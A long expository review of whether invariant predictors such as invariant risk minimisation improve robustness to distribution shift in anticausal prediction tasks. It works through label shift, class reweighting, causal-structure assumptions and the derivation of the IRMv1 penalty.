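# Invariant predictors in anticausal learning: do they improve robustness to distribution shift?

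## Predicting causes from effects, and why invariance was proposed for it

A prediction problem is anticausal when the label (the quantity to predict) is a cause of the input (the data used to predict it), and causal when the input causes the label. Diagnosis is a common example of an anticausal problem, because a tumour alters an X-ray image and the model predicts the tumour from the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) drew this distinction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* and argued that it affects how well a model performs when its data change, for example when a hospital starts to see sicker patients.

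Invariant predictors are one proposed remedy for such changes. An invariant predictor uses only features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every data source. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) presented invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for training such predictors from several data sources. They expected the search for invariance to help in anticausal problems. Whether it does depends partly on what "anticausal" means, and researchers have used the word for rather different tasks.

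### Environments and unstable correlations

Most supervised models are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training data and chooses the model with the lowest average error on them. Theory supports this choice when new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, ERM can fail, as Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network that learns to label green scenes as cows makes few training errors but then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

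In the pooled data, the grass and the animal's shape both predict the label, so a learner has no basis for preferring one to the other. Keeping the sources separate provides one. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but not equally so, while the link between the animal's shape and the label should be the same. Arjovsky and colleagues call each such source an environment, which might be a hospital, a camera or a period. They also point out that standard practice discards this information. For example, the makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would match.

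The goal is then low error in the worst environment. Write $R^e(f)$ for the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Its out-of-distribution risk is

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains every environment that the predictor might meet, including ones that contributed no training data, so nobody can directly measure the predictor's error over the whole set. More data from the old environments would not fix this. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) notes that no way of choosing a predictor on the old data controls its error in a new environment unless some assumption links the new environment to the old ones. Arjovsky and colleagues take their assumption from the theory of causation.

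### What an intervention changes

A structural equation model has one assignment for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these assignments and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new distribution, which is treated as a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that leaves the average of the label given its direct causes unchanged, keeps the label's noise within a finite range and creates no causal loop.

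Their running example has three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

One can think of $X_1$ as exposure to a risk factor, $Y$ as the severity of a disease and $X_2$ as a symptom. The task is to predict $Y$, and the training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which changes with the environment. A regression on both variables puts a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the symptom, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The weight on the risk factor is only 0.09 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

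ERM therefore puts most of its weight on the symptom, which minimizes error on the training data. If an intervention then sets $X_2$ to a million, as a broken instrument might, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the rule "predict $X_1$" is as accurate as before. Of these regressions, only that rule has a worst-case error that stays finite. In this example, the stable feature is the cause, $X_1$, and the unstable feature is the symptom, $X_2$.

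### Why the direction matters

Any joint distribution of input and label factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

Both factorizations are mathematically correct, but Schölkopf and colleagues argue that only the one that follows the causal direction splits the distribution into parts that can change separately. They assume that the mechanism, P(effect given cause), contains no information about P(cause), so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. This assumption is called the principle of independent mechanisms.

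Altitude and temperature illustrate the principle. Raising a city would make it colder, but heating it would not change its altitude. The physics by which altitude affects temperature is the same in Austria and Switzerland, even if their cities are at different altitudes. No comparable fixed rule determines altitude from temperature. The principle is an assumption about how the world usually works, and it can fail, for instance when evolution or an engineer has tuned two mechanisms to each other.

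In a causal problem, the principle implies that a new distribution of inputs leaves P(label given input) as it was. This is covariate shift. Its counterpart in an anticausal problem is label shift (Schölkopf and colleagues use the older name, prior probability shift): some labels become more common, and the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. The quantity that a classifier estimates then moves, by Bayes' rule:

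$$P'(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P'(Y)}{\sum_{y} P(X \mid y)\,P'(y)}.$$

Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. A patient with the symptom has about an 8% chance of having the disease in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 69% chance in a specialist hospital where 20% do. The biology is the same in both places, but a classifier trained in the clinic would badly underestimate the probability of disease in the hospital. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the error with Bayes' rule, which is why Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(input given label) and inverting it, instead of learning P(label given input) directly.

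The inverse can also be awkward to learn. Let $X = Y + \text{noise}$, with $Y$ uniform between 0 and 10 and the noise uniform between −1 and 1. The average of $X$ given $Y$ is $Y$. The average of $Y$ given $X$ equals $X$ only when $X$ is between 1 and 9. Outside that interval its slope halves, because $Y$ cannot leave its range. If $Y$ has a different range in a new environment, the slope changes at different points.

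Neither predicting effects from causes nor predicting causes from effects is guaranteed to be robust to distribution shift. Mechanisms can change too, as when a new scanner alters what a tumour looks like. Schölkopf and colleagues also caution that, under covariate shift, a model fitted to limited data may be accurate only where the training inputs were dense.

Schölkopf and colleagues' main testable claim concerns semi-supervised learning, which supplements a small labelled dataset with unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X). They should not help in a causal problem, where P(X) contains no information about P(Y given X), but they may help in an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. Among 31 regression datasets, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven that they classed as anticausal or confounded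 (p = 0.0156, the smallest value their two-sided test can return for seven datasets). It usually made little improvement on the nine that they classed as causal (p = 0.65). They sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and their two collections of classification benchmarks included only four causal datasets in total. These results give the claim modest support, but they concern what can be learned from P(X) within one distribution and do not test what happens when distributions change.

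Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, regard most machine learning tasks as anticausal and see no reason to expect strong generalisation in such tasks, meaning generalisation outside the range of the training data. In the causal direction, they argue, a model that has identified the mechanism may be able to extrapolate, because the mechanism applies to any input. In the anticausal direction, the model must learn the inverse of a mechanism. The inverse can be badly behaved even when the mechanism is simple, so a small measurement error in the effect may produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred cause.

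Kilbertus and colleagues propose search as a remedy, without using invariance. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program would run a realistic rendering engine over a library of objects and angles until it reproduced the photograph, then return the name of the object. Given a deterministic causal model and a finite list of causes, this always finds a valid cause if one exists. They add that such a procedure cannot be fooled, which seems too strong, since a scrawl that could equally be a 1 or a 7 has valid causes with different labels. The procedure also needs an accurate causal model, which is hard to obtain for a chest X-ray. They concede that anticausal prediction often works well in practice, partly because a coarse property such as a digit's class is far easier to recover than the writer's brain state that produced it. Their argument removes a reason to expect generalisation, but it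 does not prove that generalisation fails.

### Does the label cause the image, or the image the label?

All of this assumes that we can tell whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label, and researchers disagree about handwritten digits. Schölkopf and colleagues call digit recognition anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 causes a motor pattern, which produces the image.

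Arjovsky and colleagues reply in a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma, that closes their paper. Eric believes that most supervised problems, including image classification, are causal, because a person looks at the pixels and picks a label, and the model imitates that person. Several people often label the same image to make the label close to a deterministic function of it. If annotators work the same way everywhere, P(label given image) is the same in every environment. Irma concludes that ERM has a great chance of succeeding on such problems, which would explain its good record and leave less room for invariance to improve on it.

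Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a test for whether a prediction task is causal or anticausal. If digitally editing the image before anyone assigns the label could change the label, the image causes the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a laboratory's biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could change a doctor's visual grading of the photograph as benign, suspicious or malignant, so predicting the grade is causal. Predicting the outlines that radiologists draw around tumours on brain scans is causal for the same reason.

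For handwritten digits, the test gives both answers, depending on what the label represents. Editing the scan cannot change which digit the writer meant, but it can change which digit an annotator sees. The two camps are talking about different variables, which agree on nearly every digit. The choice matters little for clearly written digits, because when an image leaves almost no doubt about its class, Bayes' rule gives nearly the same answer for any ordinary mix of classes. It matters for ambiguous inputs, which are common in medicine.

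Some labels are hard to classify as causes or effects of the input. A radiology report may depend more on blood tests the radiologist has seen than on anything in the scan, even though it seems to follow from the image. Castro and colleagues use this case to argue that one must know how a dataset was produced before deciding its causal direction.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a compromise, the "Agnostic Hypothesis", in which hidden factors cause both the image and the label. The problem reduces to the anticausal case if the label captures those factors almost without error, and to the causal case if the image does. This is sensible as a general picture, but one argument offered for it is weaker. It holds that the image cannot cause the label because image classifiers are unstable across domains and easy to fool. That instability is a property of classifiers trained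 on limited data, and the annotators' P(label given image) may still be perfectly stable.

The same gap appears in the cow example. By Eric's reasoning, telling cows from camels is an annotation problem, since anyone who sees a cow on a beach will label it a cow. P(label given image) never changes, but ERM still fails because the training set has hardly any cows on sand. Eric and Irma allow for this in the dialogue, agreeing that ERM can fail when inputs from different environments do not overlap, when data are scarce or when the model has too little capacity. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) treats the same example as anticausal because it takes the process of interest to be the one that generated the images, not the one by which an annotator labels them.

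*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016), whose authors include Lopez-Paz and Bottou from one camp and Schölkopf from the other, scored image features by whether they looked like causes or effects of an object's presence in the scene. In all twenty object categories, the 1% of features that scored as most anticausal were more closely tied to the object itself than the 1% that scored as most causal. With the top 20% of features, the pattern held in 16 categories. The scores are estimates of causal direction, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an effect of the label can be the dependable feature, which one would not expect from the three-variable example above.

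### The conjecture, and the tasks it might apply to

Irma grants that ERM suits annotation problems, then turns to problems where nobody produces the label by looking at the input. Her first example is an X-ray image paired with the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. Her others are self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts parts of the input from other parts (such as missing words from the rest of a sentence), and the unsupervised recovery of the factors that caused the input. She says any of these could be an anticausal problem in which P(label given input) changes across environments, and she expects that searching for invariance may help in such cases.

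The paper is cautiously worded and tests none of the three cases. In both of its experiments, a synthetic regression and Colored MNIST (digits tinted so that colour is a misleading cue), the input includes a cause of the label that the model can use instead. The reasoning is also incomplete, because a changing P(label given input) explains why ERM might fail but does not show that the input contains features whose relation to the label stays the same.

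Whether such features exist depends on how the label arises, and three kinds of task need separate treatment.

| Task | Origin of the label | Example | What should stay fixed, if mechanisms are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Someone assigns it by looking at the input | Outlining a tumour on a scan | P(label given input), as long as annotators work alike |
| Fully anticausal | It precedes the input, and every useful feature is its effect | Predicting a biopsy result from an image of the lesion | P(input given label) |
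| Mixed | Some features are its causes and others its effects | Predicting heart disease from smoking history and chest pain | P(label given its causes) |

The three-variable example is a mixed task, and much of the theory of invariant prediction addresses such tasks. According to *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, the favoured assumption in the field is that an invariant mechanism generates the label while the mechanisms behind the inputs change. This assumption doesn't help in a fully anticausal task, because the inputs include no causes of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all the environments they admit only if it uses nothing but the direct causes of the label. In a fully anticausal task, only a constant predictor meets that condition. A predictor that uses the inputs can therefore be invariant only across a narrower set of environments, in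 which some of the label's effects keep a stable relation to it.

The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Schölkopf and colleagues counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if even one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it, so their evidence also covers mixed tasks. An X-ray, for example, partly reflects a patient's age, which may be one of the causes of a tumour. Selection complicates even the biopsy example because doctors refer patients for a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, as Castro and colleagues point out. The images in such a dataset therefore depend on referral habits as well as on the disease, so P(image given disease) would differ at a hospital with different habits.

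Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, set out the conditions that different causal structures call for. If the label causes the input, the features should have the same distribution in every environment once the label is known. If the input causes the label, the label should have the same distribution in every environment once the features are known. Imposing the first condition on a problem of the second kind can make a model discard signal it needs. A single dataset can also call for more than one condition. In their example of hospital records, symptoms are effects of the disease, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond to both the disease and its unrecorded severity.

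## Theory: what can stay the same when the label causes the input

The conditions that Behnam and Wang list differ in which part of the data they hold fixed, and Bayes' rule determines which of them can be true together. Let Φ be the features that a model computes from the input, and Y the label. Most methods that learn from several environments try to make one of these distributions equal across them:

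- P(Y | Φ), so that the same features imply the same chance of disease everywhere.
- P(Φ | Y), so that patients with the disease show the same mix of features everywhere, and so do patients without it.
- P(Φ), so that the overall mix of features is the same everywhere, whatever the labels.

IRM requires a representation Φ for which one final classifier is optimal in every environment. For a binary label and the usual losses, the optimal classifier is P(Y | Φ), so this is equivalent to requiring that P(Y | Φ) be equal across environments.

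For a yes/no label, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P_e(Y=1\mid\Phi)}{P_e(Y=0\mid\Phi)} = \frac{P_e(\Phi\mid Y=1)}{P_e(\Phi\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P_e(Y=1)}{P_e(Y=0)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the features indicate disease. If the label causes the features by a fixed mechanism, this ratio is the same in every environment. The second factor is the odds of disease before seeing the features. When prevalence changes, both this factor and the left-hand side change, unless the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, meaning that the features completely determine the label. Outside that case, P(Φ | Y) and P(Y | Φ) can't both stay fixed when prevalence changes.

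The third condition, that P(Φ) is equal across environments, also conflicts with the other two when prevalence varies. If P(Φ) and P(Y | Φ) are both equal across environments, so is the joint distribution, and therefore the prevalence. If P(Φ | Y) is fixed, P(Φ) is a mixture of two fixed distributions weighted by the prevalence, so it changes with the prevalence unless the features are useless for predicting Y. When prevalence is equal across environments, features with a fixed P(Φ | Y) meet all three conditions.

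Imposing the wrong condition can harm prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two environments that differ only in disease prevalence, 50% in one and 90% in the other. A model whose features have the same distribution in both must predict the disease equally often in both. If it predicts the disease half the time, which is the correct rate for the first environment, it misses the disease in at least 40 of every 100 patients in the second. (They put its accuracy there at 20% at most, but their numbers give 60%.) They also show that requiring equal P(Φ | Y) can do harm when the input causes the label and only the input's distribution changes. The raw input already gives an invariant predictor in that case, but for almost every pair of input distributions, a method that meets the requirement has to discard every informative feature.

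### One sign, two hospitals

The symptom in the earlier example appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so as a diagnostic test it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The prevalence of the disease is 10% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, and each hospital sees 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the sign and the disease | 90 | 450 |
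| Patients with the sign but not the disease | 90 | 50 |
| Chance of disease if the sign is present | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of disease if the sign is absent | 1.2% | 10% |
| Share of patients with the sign | 18% | 50% |

The mechanism is the same in both hospitals, so P(Φ | Y) is equal and the likelihood ratio of a positive sign is 9 in both. P(Φ) and P(Y | Φ) differ between the hospitals, and the sign fails IRM's condition even though its mechanism is stable.

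The condition still fails if we drop the sign. With no features, the best prediction is a 10% chance of disease in hospital A and 50% in hospital B, so no constant predictor is optimal in both. Wang and Veitch (2022) make the general point in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the set of representations IRM searches for is usually empty in anticausal problems, because prevalence shifts.

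In a fully anticausal task, then, IRM needs both stable prevalence and a stable mechanism, unless the features determine the label or, as with clearly written digits, nearly do. If the sign had 99.9% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result would mean a 99.1% chance of disease in hospital A and 99.9% in hospital B, a difference that would matter in few applications.

The harm also depends on how the model is used. If it only gives a yes-or-no diagnosis and all mistakes count equally, "disease if and only if the sign is present" remains the best rule at any prevalence between 10% and 90%. But a much smaller change in prevalence makes the model's probabilities wrong, which matters to a hospital that uses them to decide who gets a risky treatment.

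### Balancing the classes

Since prevalence causes the trouble, one repair is to remove the differences in prevalence before looking for invariance. Wang and Veitch define a version of IRM that weights each training example by

$$\frac{P_0(Y)}{P_e(Y)},$$

where $P_0$ is a reference prevalence, the same for all environments. With a reference of 50%, each patient with the disease in hospital A counts five times and each patient without it counts 0.56 times. The 90 patients with both the sign and the disease then count as 450, and the 90 with only the sign as 50. A positive sign now means a 90% chance of disease in both hospitals, and IRM's condition holds. Wang and Veitch prove that this works for any reference prevalence, provided that P(Φ | Y) is equal across environments.

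The repaired predictor gives the right probabilities only at the reference prevalence. At hospital A, it would give a patient with the sign a 90% chance of disease when the true figure is 50%. Correcting this error again requires Bayes' rule and the local prevalence. The weights also become large when a class is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each patient with the disease would count 500 times, so a handful of unusual cases could dominate training.

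The main assumption, though, is about causal direction, and Wang and Veitch tested it on a task with three binary variables. In the anticausal version, the label causes two features. One agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while the other agrees with it 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments but only 10% in the test environment. The label's frequency also differs widely across the training environments. Ordinary IRM kept using the unstable feature, and based on Wang and Veitch's reported outputs, it would be about 42% accurate in the test environment. Reweighted IRM relied almost entirely on the stable feature, which gives 75% accuracy, the best possible without the unstable feature.

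They then reversed one arrow, so that the stable feature caused the label, and kept the rates of agreement the same. This swapped the results, so that ordinary IRM found the right predictor and reweighted IRM produced the same output for every input. Weighting by the label had damaged the relationship it was meant to preserve. Before weighting, the stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in all four environments. After weighting to balance the classes, it agreed 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, so it no longer looked stable.

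This toy problem was chosen to isolate one point, but that point matters in practice. Wang and Veitch say that users of IRM routinely balance classes and often don't report it, although balancing changes which causal structure the method suits. They also note that when the classes are equally balanced in every environment, as in the original form of their toy task, the data fit both causal directions equally well and the two versions of IRM agree. Colored MNIST also has balanced classes, so success on it can't show that IRM works on an anticausal task in which class prevalence changes.

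### Why the original theory leaves nothing to predict with

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the prevalence problem by assuming that the label's average given its direct causes is the same everywhere. A label with no causes among the variables must then have the same average everywhere, which for a disease means the same prevalence.

However, they put almost no limit on what may happen to the label's effects. One admissible environment is a hospital whose scanner puts a tumour-like shadow on every healthy patient's image and on no one else's. No feature of the image has a stable relation to the disease across a set of environments that includes this one, so in a fully anticausal task their theory leaves only a constant predictor, which gives every patient the disease's prevalence as their risk. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*,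 call this predictor vacuous.

Irma's hope for the X-ray and biopsy example therefore conflicts with the paper's own definitions. It makes sense only for a smaller set of environments, which someone has to specify.

Jiang and Veitch's model adds two hidden variables: Z, a nuisance factor that affects the input but not the label, and U, a common cause of Z and the label. Only the distribution of U may differ between environments. Given U, the distribution of the other variables stays the same.

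Wang and Veitch illustrate the same kind of shift with a model that screened for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, using photographs taken in 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting affected the photographs. Staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would link brightness to the disease, and this habit could vary from clinic to clinic. Brightness is therefore an unstable feature. Vessel damage is stable, even though the label causes it, because retinopathy damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere.

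Restricting the shifts works because a predictor has to be invariant only across the allowed environments, so more predictors qualify when fewer environments are allowed. But the guarantee then covers fewer shifts. For example, a new camera that blurred fine vessels would change how the disease appears in the photograph. Under the model, such a change cannot affect any feature classed as stable. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real shifts have the structure they assume.

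Even under these restrictions prevalence can still move, since U is a cause of the label. Jiang and Veitch's strongest guarantee assumes that it doesn't: in that case, the best predictor built on the stable features in one environment is also the best such predictor in every other. Without that assumption, Wang and Veitch show that a predictor $w$ trained on the stable features in environment $e$ has the following error in a new environment $e'$:

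$$R^{e'}(w\circ\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{P_e}\!\left[\frac{P_{e'}(Y)}{P_e(Y)}\,L\big(Y, w(\Phi(X))\big)\right].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a single example. The error on each class is the same as before, and only the mix of classes differs. In the hospital example, a predictor trained in hospital A has a mean squared error of 0.055 there and 0.174 in hospital B, where the best possible is 0.09. This increase in error is bounded, but a predictor that relies on an unstable feature can do much worse if the feature's association with the label reverses. Wang and Veitch add that limited changes in prevalence seem common in practice, and infer that invariant features will often give robust predictions in anticausal problems. They offer no data on how common such changes are, and a move from screening the public to testing referred patients could easily cause a larger change.

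A predictor that uses only stable features also gives up information, such as brightness, that may be useful within any one clinic. Jiang and Veitch address this by learning the stable and unstable features separately, then using a few labelled examples from the new environment to decide how much weight to give the unstable ones. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) supports the general idea for linear models, where some data from the new environment can reduce reliance on strict causal assumptions.

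### Matching the condition to the causal structure

Wang and Veitch's retinopathy task belongs to one of the three kinds of problem that fit their assumptions. They prove that no other kind exists if only the distribution of the hidden common cause changes. The features unaffected by the nuisance factor meet a different condition in each kind.

| Structure | Example | What stays equal | What this guarantees in a new environment |
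|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label causes the stable features | Retinopathy from a photograph | P(Φ given Y) | Error changes only through prevalence |
| Confounded descendant: the stable features cause the label and share a cause with the nuisance factor | Disease from a large set of medical tests | P(Y given Φ) | The same predictor stays optimal |
| Confounded outcome: the stable features cause the label, which shares a hidden cause with the nuisance factor | Whether readers find a product review helpful | P(Φ) | Nothing, without further assumptions |

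IRM belongs in the second row, which includes the mixed tasks in the original paper. For the first row, Wang and Veitch recommend class-conditional matching, which trains the model to make P(Φ | Y) equal across environments, or reweighted IRM as a weaker substitute. Stable features always meet both conditions, but a model can meet them across the training environments and still depend on unstable features.

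Wang and Veitch cite a comparison on real data in which methods that matched features within each class consistently beat methods that matched the overall distribution. They attribute this to the benchmarks being anticausal. The explanation is plausible, but they classified the benchmarks after the results were known. Eric's argument in the IRM dialogue also implies that image datasets labelled by annotators aren't anticausal.

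Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider how a nuisance attribute, such as lighting or background, becomes associated with the label. The label may cause the attribute, a hidden variable may cause both, or the selection of examples may link them. In their main model, the stable features cause the label. These features are independent of the attribute within each class if the label causes the attribute or if selection links the two. If a hidden variable causes both the label and the attribute, the features are independent of the attribute overall but not within each class. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid in every case, so an algorithm that always imposes the same one will fail on some dataset.

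In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse the arrow in their main model so that the label causes the stable features. Conditioning on the label is then correct however the attribute became associated with it, because once the label is known, the attribute carries no further information about the stable features. If the distribution of those features also differs between environments, one has to condition on the environment as well. Requiring the stable features to be independent of the attribute within each class and environment is therefore valid throughout their anticausal model. Knowing that a task is fully anticausal removes the difficulty in their main model, which is choosing what to condition on.

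Their experiments use the main model, but most of them concern attributes caused by the label, for which both models call for the same condition. The most informative one uses photographs of toys in five categories, with lighting that strongly predicts the category in training and not at all in the test. Kaur and colleagues trained the same network with four different conditions on its features:

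| Features made independent of lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and environment | 85.4% |

Their theory predicts this order. The environments contained different toys, which explains why conditioning on the environment helped. When they increased the penalty weight, accuracy fell below 40% under a wrong condition but hardly changed under the right one.

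The comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, where the best possible accuracy was 75%, Kaur and colleagues' method reached 70.4%, against 50.0% for IRM and 30.9% for ERM. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, its accuracy in the worst-off group was 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for the best competing method and 66.0% for ERM. But on Colored MNIST and in the lighting test, their method received the colour or lighting of every training image, and the other methods didn't. In the lighting test, even the worst condition in the table scored seven points above ERM's 65.5%, which suggests that knowing the lighting helped considerably by itself. They also tuned every method on data from the test environment, which isn't available in a real deployment. The comparison among conditions is less affected by these problems because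 all four runs had the same information.

All of this requires knowing the causal structure. Behnam and Wang try to infer it from the data by measuring how badly the learned features violate each of the three conditions and giving most weight to the one they violate least. On data simulated from known structures, their method picked the right one at least 95% of the time with 5,000 samples, but with 500 it found the anticausal structure only 68% of the time. They also built tests from three published networks of causal relations, two of them medical, and the method was right in 75% to 95% of runs. None of these tests was anticausal, because the networks had no suitable label whose relevant variables were all its effects. This may be a hint that fully anticausal tasks are uncommon in records that list many variables.

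The results were less clear on real images from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Behnam and Wang trained on three styles at a time and found that none of the conditions held exactly in any of the four combinations. The closest was equal P(Φ | Y) when they left out paintings or sketches, and equal P(Y | Φ) when they left out photographs or cartoons. How the labels arose can't depend on which style a researcher leaves out, so which condition comes closest must partly reflect the training set. Behnam and Wang accordingly describe the result as the closest structure, not one they have identified.

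Behnam and Wang also say that IRM did worse than ERM on Colored MNIST because it imposed the wrong condition, but this explanation doesn't follow. As Arjovsky and colleagues had pointed out, the shape of the digit meets both conditions when the classes are balanced. The method that imposed the condition Behnam and Wang consider right came last, with 10.3%.

### When no single predictor will do

If P(Y | Φ) changes for every useful choice of features, an alternative to looking for one predictor is to tell the model where each input came from. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, give a lower bound on how much this can reduce error. Suppose that the most likely label, given the input and some information about its source, is always more probable than the runner-up by at least γ, and that this label differs between two randomly drawn sources for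 the same input with probability at least ε. Ignoring the source then raises the error rate by at least γε/2, regardless of the amount of data or the quality of the features.

A change in prevalence alone can create this situation. If prevalence in hospital A fell to 5%, a patient with the sign would have only a 32% chance of disease, and the best guess would be "healthy". Following the sign gives a 10% error rate in both hospitals. A rule that also used the hospital would have a 5% error rate in A and still 10% in B. But it would miss every case of the disease in A, so a hospital may not prefer the rule with the lower error rate.

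Zhu and colleagues' examples come from disagreement among people, not from anticausal mechanisms. In one dataset, different annotators rated the sentiment of the same sentences on a five-point scale and often disagreed. ERM reached 49.1% accuracy and IRM 48.1%. Adding a demographic profile of the annotator to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. The profiles may have been detailed enough to identify individuals, since age and upbringing seem unlikely to explain such a large gain. On Amazon reviews, where the extra information was 20 other reviews by the same person, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

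They expected little benefit on PACS, because one classifier can recognise a dog in any style, and extra information about the style added at most 1.6 percentage points. They give this as the reason ERM is so hard to beat on standard image benchmarks. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* instead partly attributes this to invariance methods whose assumed structure doesn't match the real problem. The two explanations are compatible, because an invariance method can assume the wrong structure and also have little left to correct.

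## How invariant risk minimisation works and what has been proved for it

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for problems in which one predictor can be right in every environment. They split a model into the representation Φ and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (They call $w$ a classifier even when it predicts a number.) IRM minimises the total training error subject to a condition on $w$:

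$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $w\circ\Phi$ means applying Φ first and then $w$. The condition holds if, for every training environment, retraining $w$ on that environment alone with Φ fixed would not lower the error there. Without the condition, the objective is ERM with equal weight on each environment.

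The problem is hard to solve directly because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking a single candidate for Φ would mean training a separate classifier in every environment, and training a neural network changes Φ at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty that takes little compute, and called the result IRMv1.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

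The first step is to minimise the error plus λ times a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in each environment. The obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, behaves badly even in the three-variable example, where a risk factor $X_1$ causes the severity of a disease $Y$, which causes a symptom $X_2$. Suppose the representation Φ consists of the features $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and $w$ puts a weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The number $c$ controls how much of the symptom Φ includes, and $c=0$ is the invariant choice. With a noise variance of 10, the penalty is 0 at $c=0$, 83 at $c=0.1$, 1.7 at $c=1$ and 0.83 at $c=10$. The penalty is large for small nonzero $c$ because the best classifier in that environment uses the symptom, and the more Φ shrinks the symptom, the larger the weight the classifier needs to compensate.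 Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore move a nonzero $c$ further from 0.

A better penalty measures how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier. In least-squares regression, $w$ is optimal exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so the penalty can be the squared difference between the two sides. In the example, this penalty is $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second, and both fall smoothly to zero as $c$ approaches 0.

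Training can shrink the penalty in this version without changing any prediction. For example, dividing the features Φ by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier $w$ by 1,000 makes the penalty a million times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only Φ. This does not limit which predictors can be learned, because any invertible change to $w$ can be made in Φ instead.

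They then show that, for linear models, the fixed classifier can be the single number 1. Let $v$ be the coefficients of the whole predictor. For convex losses, $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the error changes when one scales all the predictions up or down together. IRMv1 applies the same test to neural networks and other losses:

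$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

Φ is now the entire predictor, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. The gradient measures how much the error in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly. With λ at zero, the objective reduces to ERM, and a large λ puts nearly all the weight on the penalty. The paper's sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. It also estimates each squared gradient by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches, since squaring one noisy estimate would on average overstate the penalty.

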